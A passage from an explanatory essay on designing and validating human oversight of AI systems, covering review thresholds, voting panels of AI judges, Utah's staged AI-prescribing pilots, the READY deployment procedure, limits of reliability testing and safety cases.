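The choice doesn't have to be between these two designs, because the team can move the threshold. If p is the chance that a particular answer is wrong, r the price of a review, h the harm from an error, c the catch rate and s the share of right answers that reviewers spoil, a review is worth its price when

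p > (r/h + s)/(c + s).

If an error costs $20, the threshold is 37.5%. The 2,000 flagged answers are wrong 30% of the time on average, so reviewing all of them loses money, but reviewing only the most doubtful could still pay. If an error costs $5,000, the threshold falls to 2.9%. It can't go much lower however costly errors become, because below a 2.8% chance of error even free review would do harm, as these reviewers would spoil more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

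The formula requires calibrated confidence scores and is based on a fixed catch rate. People tend to overlook rare errors, so the catch rate is probably lower among the confident answers. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher than the formula gives.

### How many votes to require

An ensemble that approves or rejects answers has a threshold, which is the number of members that must approve. Majority voting is the usual choice, but it makes sense only if accepting a bad answer does about as much harm as rejecting a good one.

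Suppose five AI judges each approve 80% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. They assess 1,000 good and 1,000 bad answers. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting each false rejection as 1.

| Approvals needed | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | False acceptance costs 0.1 | False acceptance costs 1 | False acceptance costs 4 |
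|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 763 | 76 | 763 | 3,052 |
| 2 | 7 | 367 | 44 | 374 | 1,475 |
| 3 | 58 | 104 | 68 | 162 | 474 |
| 4 | 263 | 16 | 265 | 279 | 327 |
| 5 | 672 | 1 | 672 | 673 | 676 |

A team that collects ideas for later checking should require two approvals, while a team that releases code to customers should require four. Requiring a majority is best only in the middle column.

Li and Hai tested how much such choices matter with real models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (July 2026). In their study, 28 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cast 174,384 votes on four kinds of question: whether evidence supported a claim, whether a worked mathematics solution was right, whether a short program was correct, and whether an answer was true or a popular misconception. Li and Hai used half of the questions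 to choose thresholds for panels of three to nine members and measured the results on the other half.

Li and Hai measure loss as the share of good items that a panel rejects plus κ times the share of bad items that it accepts. κ is the ratio of bad items to good ones, multiplied by the harm of a false acceptance relative to that of a false rejection. If one item in ten is bad and a false acceptance is 45 times as harmful as a false rejection, κ is 1/9 × 45, or 5. They proved that the best threshold never becomes more lenient as κ rises.

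Majority voting had a loss of 60.25, averaged over values of κ from ¼ to 4 and multiplied by 100. Choosing the threshold by cost, as if errors were independent, lowered the loss to 52.50, and accounting for the measured correlations lowered it further to 50.77. The total reduction was about 16% of the loss for majority voting, and 82% of it came from the cost-based threshold alone.

Correlation still limits what a panel can achieve with any threshold. Among open-weight models from different families, the hidden scores behind the votes had average correlations of about 0.6. The small extra gain means only that modelling the correlation did little to improve the choice of threshold. The modelling changed the threshold in 41% of cases, so many of the alternative thresholds must have been nearly as good as each other. A team with plenty of labelled cases can skip the modelling and measure the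 loss at each threshold directly.

Correlated errors can make unanimous approval weaker evidence than approval by all but one model. This can happen when models share more errors on bad items than on good ones. Li and Hai show this for a hypothetical panel of nine, in which a 9–0 vote favours acceptance less strongly than an 8–1 vote. A team that requires unanimity for its most dangerous decisions should therefore check how often its judges are unanimously wrong.

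The main experiment had the models answer in one word, without reasoning first, and close to half of the items were bad. In most applications, far fewer answers are bad and some false acceptances are very harmful. The thresholds from this experiment are therefore unlikely to suit a hospital, but the method of choosing them can still be useful there.

### When a mitigation fails

For every mitigation, the team should write down how it could fail, how anyone would notice, and what the system should do next. The team can detect some failures without knowing the correct answers. For example, if a confidence threshold normally flags 20% of cases and the share drops to 12% after a model update, either the scores or the mix of cases has probably changed. A drop in the share of errors caught is harder to see, but planted errors can reveal it.

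The system's designers should decide in advance what happens when it flags more cases than the reviewers can handle. If the reviewers can handle 2,000 cases a day and the system flags 3,000, it could hold the extra 1,000 until the next day or release them without review. If nobody has chosen between these options, the reviewers will probably hurry, and no record will show that anything went wrong. Holding the cases is better for diagnoses that can wait a day, while film recommendations can go out unchecked. The designers should also ensure that if an automatic check crashes, the software does not treat the missing result as a pass.

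Some errors will get past every safeguard, so the people they affect need a way to reverse them. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a sales platform that lets sellers blocked as suspected bots appeal to a person or upload identification.

### Loosening review in stages

A team can't set the right amount of review before it knows how often the system is wrong in use. Under staged oversight, people therefore check every output at first, then check fewer as evidence about the error rate accumulates.

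ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one example, Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions, which began in autumn 2026. Adults give an app from the company Nolla Health photos of their face and clinical details, and the system chooses among treatments that doctors approved beforehand. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. From then on, physicians review a weekly sample.

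The Utah Office of AI Policy gives a somewhat different outline, perhaps because it describes this type of pilot in general. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. The second stage requires weekly reviews, and the third requires monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, a system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are conditions that must block a prescription or send the patient to a person. For Nolla these include pregnancy, severe acne and an age under 18.

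The restrictions probably improve safety as much as the reviews do. The system can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, so its worst errors are milder than those of a system that could prescribe pills. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also gives Nolla an incentive to be careful, because it prohibits the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

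Agreement between physicians and the AI on a hundred patients would be weak evidence for taking each step. A system whose true agreement rate was 92% would still reach 95% on 100 cases almost one time in five. The state office speaks of hundreds of cases, which would be better. Agreement can also be misleading, because physicians who see the AI's choice first may go along with it. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use, but it is hard to tell how much that proves without knowing whether they judged the cases independently. A stronger test would have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, and would count dangerous disagreements separately from differences in preference.

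Testing the hard stops takes even more cases. If 10 of the first 100 patients have a condition that should block the prescription and the system catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 patients with such a condition and no misses. Developers can run made-up patients through the system before launch instead of waiting for real ones. According to the state office, independent auditors also stress-test the safeguards of its pilots.

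Replacing daily reviews with samples requires evidence about patient outcomes, such as side effects and later doctor visits, because physicians reading the same photos may make the same mistakes as the system. Sampling also protects fewer patients. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month share a fault, an audit of 10% has only about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling works well for detecting a general decline in a system's performance, but it could miss a rare and serious fault for months.

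Utah's other pilots set different conditions. A company called Legion renews existing psychiatric prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. In the oldest pilot, Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. It originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to leave the first stage, but now needs 250 within each group of medications. This change is sensible because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are weak evidence that it can renew antidepressants correctly. The state made the change during a year when physicians were pressing for better supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter about the Doctronic pilot from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

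In the pilots, companies must also report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full review by physicians. This is easy with 100 patients, but with 10,000 the company may no longer have enough physicians on call and would realistically have to stop prescribing for a while. A change of model should arguably also return the system to an earlier stage, because the agreement rate was measured on the old model.

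### The case for fewer mitigations

A design with six mitigations isn't necessarily safer than one with two. Li and Hai found that taking the majority of three answers from the same model lowered the loss by only 0.001 on average, on a scale where one model's loss is usually several tenths. Larger panels of different models helped more, but unevenly:

| Task | Loss with 3 models | Loss with 25 models | Random draws in which 25 did better |
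|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against evidence | 0.245 | 0.194 | 74% |
| Checking mathematics solutions | 0.895 | 0.921 | 44% |
| Reviewing code | 0.527 | 0.458 | 68% |
| Spotting misconceptions | 0.522 | 0.467 | 62% |

On mathematics, the extra 22 models made the panels slightly worse on average, perhaps because many of the small ones did little better than guessing. Even on the other tasks, a quarter to two fifths of the enlarged panels did no better than the three models they started from.

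Simple designs are also easier to test. Six mitigations with three settings each can be combined in 729 ways, while two can be combined in nine. A team with 300 labelled cases can't compare 729 versions fairly, and the best version's score will be partly due to luck. Someone also has to measure every threshold again whenever the model changes.

A team can reasonably start with the best single model and one mitigation aimed at the most harmful error. It then adds another mitigation only if that removes enough errors on cases not used in the design, and later removes each one in turn to see whether anything gets worse.

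That last test is risky for safeguards against rare disasters. A few hundred ordinary cases will almost never include the disaster a safeguard is meant for, so removing it will seem to do no harm. The disaster backups that saved PocketOS's data would have failed this test on nearly any day before the deletion. When harm can't be undone, a safeguard that takes few resources and works independently of the others is worth keeping even if it has never caught anything.

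## How can a combination be shown to be reliable enough?

After choosing a combination, a team has to find out whether its error rate is low enough for users. The most direct way is to run the whole system, including the human reviewers, on new cases and count the errors that get through. This works for error rates of a few per cent or a few per thousand. Confirming much lower rates would take more test cases than anyone can collect, so the team has to rely partly on an argument about how the system works.

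### Testing everything together

Suppose a team tests each part separately. The AI system gets 10% of cases wrong, the confidence score flags 60% of those errors, and reviewers correct 70% of the errors in a practice set where half the answers are wrong. From these figures, the team would expect a residual error rate of 5.8%. In real use, though, most flagged answers are right and the reviewers have a queue to clear. If they correct only 40% of the flagged errors, the residual rate is 7.6%. Each separate test was accurate, but the reviewers were tested in conditions that made errors easier to spot.

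An end-to-end test needs the reviewers who will do the job, working with their usual screen, time limits and number of cases. Errors should be about as common as in real use. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases belong to the test, since people tend to check more carefully when they know they are being tested.

The hardest errors to count are those that every mitigation misses, because nothing records them. If a practice counted only the errors that its reviewers corrected, the count would fall to zero if they stopped reading, even if the outputs still contained errors. To estimate how many errors are missed, the team has to draw a random sample of finished outputs, including those that nothing flagged, and have experts work out the right answers from the source documents without seeing the AI's.

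### Removing mitigations and planting faults

The end-to-end error rate doesn't show which mitigations are reducing errors. The team can find out by removing one at a time and repeating the test, but the results are easy to misread when two mitigations catch the same errors. Suppose that, out of 100 errors, an automatic check catches 80 and a reviewer catches 75, and that 70 errors are caught by both. Removing the check lets only 10 more errors through, and removing the reviewer lets only 5 more through, so each can look unimportant even though removing both would let 85 more through.

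| Mitigations in use | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Both | 15 |
| Reviewer only | 25 |
| Check only | 20 |
| Neither | 100 |

Removing the check alone adds 10 errors and removing the reviewer alone adds 5, but removing both adds 85. The team therefore has to retest the remaining mitigations after each removal before it removes another. It can often use saved outputs to simulate removing an automatic check, but it needs a new trial with the reviewers if they will know that the check is gone, because they may work differently.

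A team can use planted errors to estimate how many natural errors got through, as well as to measure the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose the team plants 50 errors, and the mitigations stop 40 of them along with 120 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the 120 are about 80% of all natural errors, so there were about 150 and about 30 got through. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot.

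A team can also plant failures in the safeguards. It might crash an automatic check, disconnect a source of documents or double the reviewers' workload, then see whether the system responds as its designers intended. PocketOS could have tried to delete a dummy volume with each of its access tokens, which would have shown that a token for managing web addresses could also delete data.

### The READY procedure

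In September 2026 Chatrath and colleagues published a formal procedure for such decisions, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). It works like this:

1. The organisation defines success for one kind of work. It may require only the right answer, or also that the agent found the necessary evidence and followed the rules.
2. The agent works through a set of representative cases alone. The team records each result, whether it was a success, and any signal that could help decide which cases need review, such as the agent's confidence.
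3. Using one part of the cases, the team looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the reliability target. If every review costs the same, this is the policy that sends the fewest cases to people.
4. The team freezes that policy, including its threshold.
5. It applies the frozen policy to the remaining cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability is at or above the target.

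A team whose policy fails can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases. It needs new ones.

If people only review finished work, the team can compare many policies using the same saved runs. If people step in during a task, their decisions change what the agent does next, so the team has to run or simulate each policy separately. Chatrath and colleagues have so far tested only the simpler case, where people review finished work.

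### Sixteen systems and 750 clinical audits

The study used the hospital-record audits from CliniCARE-Bench. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the patient's record and either answered yes or no, or reported that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. An answer counted as a success if it matched the reference verdict.

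Sixteen AI systems each audited 750 cases. The researchers used a random half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. The target was 76% reliability, but they aimed for 81% on the first half, because a threshold that only just reaches its target on the cases used to choose it usually does worse on new ones. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

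GLM-5.2 failed even with the margin. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower limit was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only because its policy sent every case to a person. Its stated confidence took just five values, so there were few thresholds to choose from.

The main comparison is between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time without help on the first half of the cases. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, so GPT-5.4 would create about a third more work for reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet 5's confidence scores, which were better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60).

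The two systems were less evenly matched than those accuracy figures suggest. The published results for the second half imply that Sonnet 5 was right on 75% of those cases and GPT-5.4 on 69%. The difference in how many cases they sent to review also depends on the target. At a target of 71%, both systems' policies sent about 12% of cases to review, though GPT-5.4's policy did not qualify. At 80%, GPT-5.4's policy sent 59.2% and Sonnet 5's sent 41.6%. Chatrath and colleagues warn that review rates at a single target are a noisy basis for comparison.

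### What the study assumed about reviewers

No clinician reviewed any cases in this study. The researchers assumed that 90% of the cases sent to review would end up with the right verdict, then repeated the analysis with other values:

| Reviewed cases assumed to end up right | Review needed with GPT-5.4 | Review needed with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
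| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the difference between the two systems almost disappears. With weaker reviewers, it grows to 27 points.

The 90% is the share of reviewed answers that end up right, including many that were already right when they reached the reviewer, so it is not a catch rate. Judging from the published figures, Sonnet 5's policy sent 111 of the 375 test cases to review, and its answers were right on 61 of them. For 90% of the 111 to end up right, clinicians would have to correct about 39 of the 50 errors, or 78%, without making any right answers wrong. That is twice the catch rate of the programmers who reviewed an AI agent's code (39%).

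Chatrath and colleagues also calculated that Sonnet 5's frozen policy would still qualify with review success as low as 67.7%, and GPT-5.4's with review success as low as 80.5%. If reviewers never spoil a correct answer, these minimums correspond to catching roughly 28% and 56% of errors. With reviewers who catch 39% of errors, only Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify. These minimums are more useful than the headline result because a hospital could measure its own clinicians' catch rate and compare it with them.

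Reviewers' accuracy also limits how reliable any policy can be. If 90% of reviewed cases end up right, and the AI does worse than that on the cases it handles alone, overall reliability can't exceed 90%. Even a target of 85% required every system to send more than 90% of cases to review. A target of 76% allows almost one wrong audit in four, so although the study shows how to run such a test, it doesn't establish that any of these systems is ready for a hospital.

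The researchers are affiliated with Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI systems. The company could profit if its customers had to evaluate every kind of work separately, and again after each major change. In the study's favour, the procedure is open for others to use, and the paper includes a result the researchers did not expect. They had thought that a rule to review every verdict of missing data or ambiguity would waste reviewers' time, but on average it needed slightly less review than their own method, 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%.

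### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a combination handles n independent cases without an error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate is about 3/n. A single error would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if none is wrong | Cases needed if one is wrong |
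|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The doctors' practice that will accept one false diagnosis in 4,000 summaries would need 12,000 summaries without a false diagnosis to show that its system is reliable enough. At 200 a day, collecting them would take 60 working days. If an expert needed five minutes to compare each summary with its source, checking them all would take 1,000 hours.

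A system that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 4,000, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 12,000 cases without an error. A system with a tenth of that error rate has a 74% chance. A team that wants to pass therefore needs a system much better than the target, or a larger test that allows a few errors.

The cases must also be independent and typical of real use. Running one case five times doesn't produce five independent cases, so READY keeps repeated runs of a case together. If a clinic writes all its letters from one template, the team may learn little more from a hundred of them than from a few.

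### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below one in 10,000. Aviation engineers often require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait more than a million years on average to see a single failure with one copy running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

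Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

The calculation is less discouraging for systems that people use rarely and can test quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, software that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. An AI system that reads letters can also process years of old letters quickly. But someone has to establish the right answer for each letter, which usually takes much longer than running the software.

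Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. If engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. Engineers who want a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours, unless they already have good reason to trust the system.

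A good record on earlier projects doesn't provide enough of that trust. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test helps, but not dramatically.

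Some measurement is still useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Many uses of AI need only modest reliability, which a few thousand well-chosen cases can test.

### Why multiplying rates is no way round this

Multiplying the miss rates of separate checks can understate how often all of them miss an error, because checks often miss the same ones. If two checks each miss 1% of errors, a few hundred errors are enough to measure each rate, and multiplying the rates gives one in 10,000. To confirm that joint rate directly, a team would have to show both checks about 30,000 errors and find none that both missed. An AI system that is wrong on one case in twenty would need about 600,000 cases to produce that many errors.

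Butler and Finelli show how badly this can mislead engineers. Suppose three versions of a program control a machine by majority vote, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose two actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently and believe the system is more than 300 times safer than it is.

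*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains one useful exception, which applies when a complex system has a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. Whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on the case at hand, so engineers can multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is faulty. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses and they are 99% sure that the backup is faultless, the combined failure rate is at most about one in 100,000. Engineers may be able to justify that confidence for a few lines of code that stop a motor, but not for a neural network.

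### Safety cases

When testing can't settle the matter, engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each of these with evidence. A safety case for the doctors' practice might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At most one filed summary in 4,000 contains a false diagnosis | The three claims below, plus an end-to-end test |
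| The software rejects any diagnosis without a matching line in the source letter | Tests and inspection of the matching program |
| Reviewers catch most diagnoses that quote a real line but misread it, such as "no sign of angina" | Planted errors of this kind |
| Nobody can file an uncorrected summary by accident | Trials of the screen with real users |

A critic can then look for gaps. For instance, if someone files a letter under the wrong patient, every diagnosis in the summary will have a matching line, but the summary will still be false. The team would have to add a check of the patient's identity and give evidence that the check works.

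In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain how such arguments make very low failure rates credible in ordinary software. Engineers study the design until they are, say, 95% confident that it has no faults. Given that confidence, n hours of testing without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. The makers of a new aircraft type can therefore test enough to justify the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying, and use that year's experience to justify the next. They don't need a billion hours of testing before the first flight.

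AI systems can't get this head start, because nobody understands a neural network well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. The usual benchmarks can't make up for this, since valid statistical testing needs cases drawn at random from real use. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose trusting the AI as little as possible and guarding it with simpler components, the last of which engineers can verify by conventional means. For example, an AI system may fly a drone, with an ordinary navigation program taking over if the drone leaves its permitted airspace. The safety case for staying inside that airspace then depends on the navigation program, however badly the AI behaves.

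The layered design comes from nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. The first two don't need proof of very high reliability, because they only have to keep emergency shutdowns rare. The third has to work when it is needed.

### Objections to safety cases and guards

Many tasks have no simple guard. A simple program can check whether a drone is inside a boundary, but not whether a summary is faithful to a ten-page letter. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is a serious problem even for cars, because a guard that has to recognise pedestrians itself needs machine learning. In the 2018 Uber crash, the car's sensors detected the victim more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path. Simple emergency braking avoids that weakness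 but causes false alarms and can't prevent every type of crash. Sometimes it is better to change the task, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

Another objection, from Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, is that building confidence year by year exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the practice ethical if there is already good evidence that the early risk is tolerable.

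Safety cases also depend on judgement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Even a little doubt can matter more than the low failure rate being claimed. If experts are 99% sure that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 but have no idea what it is if they are wrong, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1%, nearly all of it from the remaining doubt.

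People who write a safety case may also set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. An official review later found the document was full of errors and had missed the main danger, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Reasonable precautions include an independent critic with the time and authority to look for gaps, and an end-to-end test that could show the safety case is wrong.

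### After release

A test result applies to the system, cases and reviewers in the test, and all three can change. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether the smaller claims in a safety case still hold. A self-driving car might record how often it passes within a metre of a pedestrian. An increase would be a warning even if the car had never hit anyone.

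Model updates are the easiest change to act on if the supplier announces them, because the team can keep using the old version until the new one has passed the test. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the team should run a fixed set of cases every day and compare the answers and confidence scores with earlier ones. This can reveal that something has changed, but the team still needs new cases for the full test.

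Distribution shift also voids the guarantee of conformal prediction, and it is harder to detect. A change in the share of flagged cases or a new type of document can be an early sign. But the AI may be confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases, so the team also needs experts to regularly check a random sample of unflagged outputs.

A team can track its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors for them to find. Suppose reviewers caught 70% of errors in the original test, and the team now plants 20 a month. If their catch rate hasn't changed, they will catch ten or fewer in only about one month in twenty. If it has fallen to 40%, they will catch ten or fewer in about seven months out of eight, so that count is a sensible trigger for a new test. The team should choose such triggers before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month.

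The amount of new testing depends on what has changed. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three situations:

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The target, the cost of review or the reviewers' success rate | Recalculate the oversight policy from the existing records |
| The definition of success | Score the saved runs again, if they contain enough detail |
| The model, its tools or the kind of cases | Run the system on cases again and repeat the whole procedure |

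Their rules leave each organisation to decide how to notice these changes. Until the new test is complete, the team can go back to reviewing every output, as Utah's prescribing pilots do after a serious failure, or, if the team has too few reviewers, stop using the system. A single error can also justify a new test. For example, if the practice finds a filed diagnosis with no matching line in the source letter, one of the claims in its safety case is false, even if the monthly averages are good.
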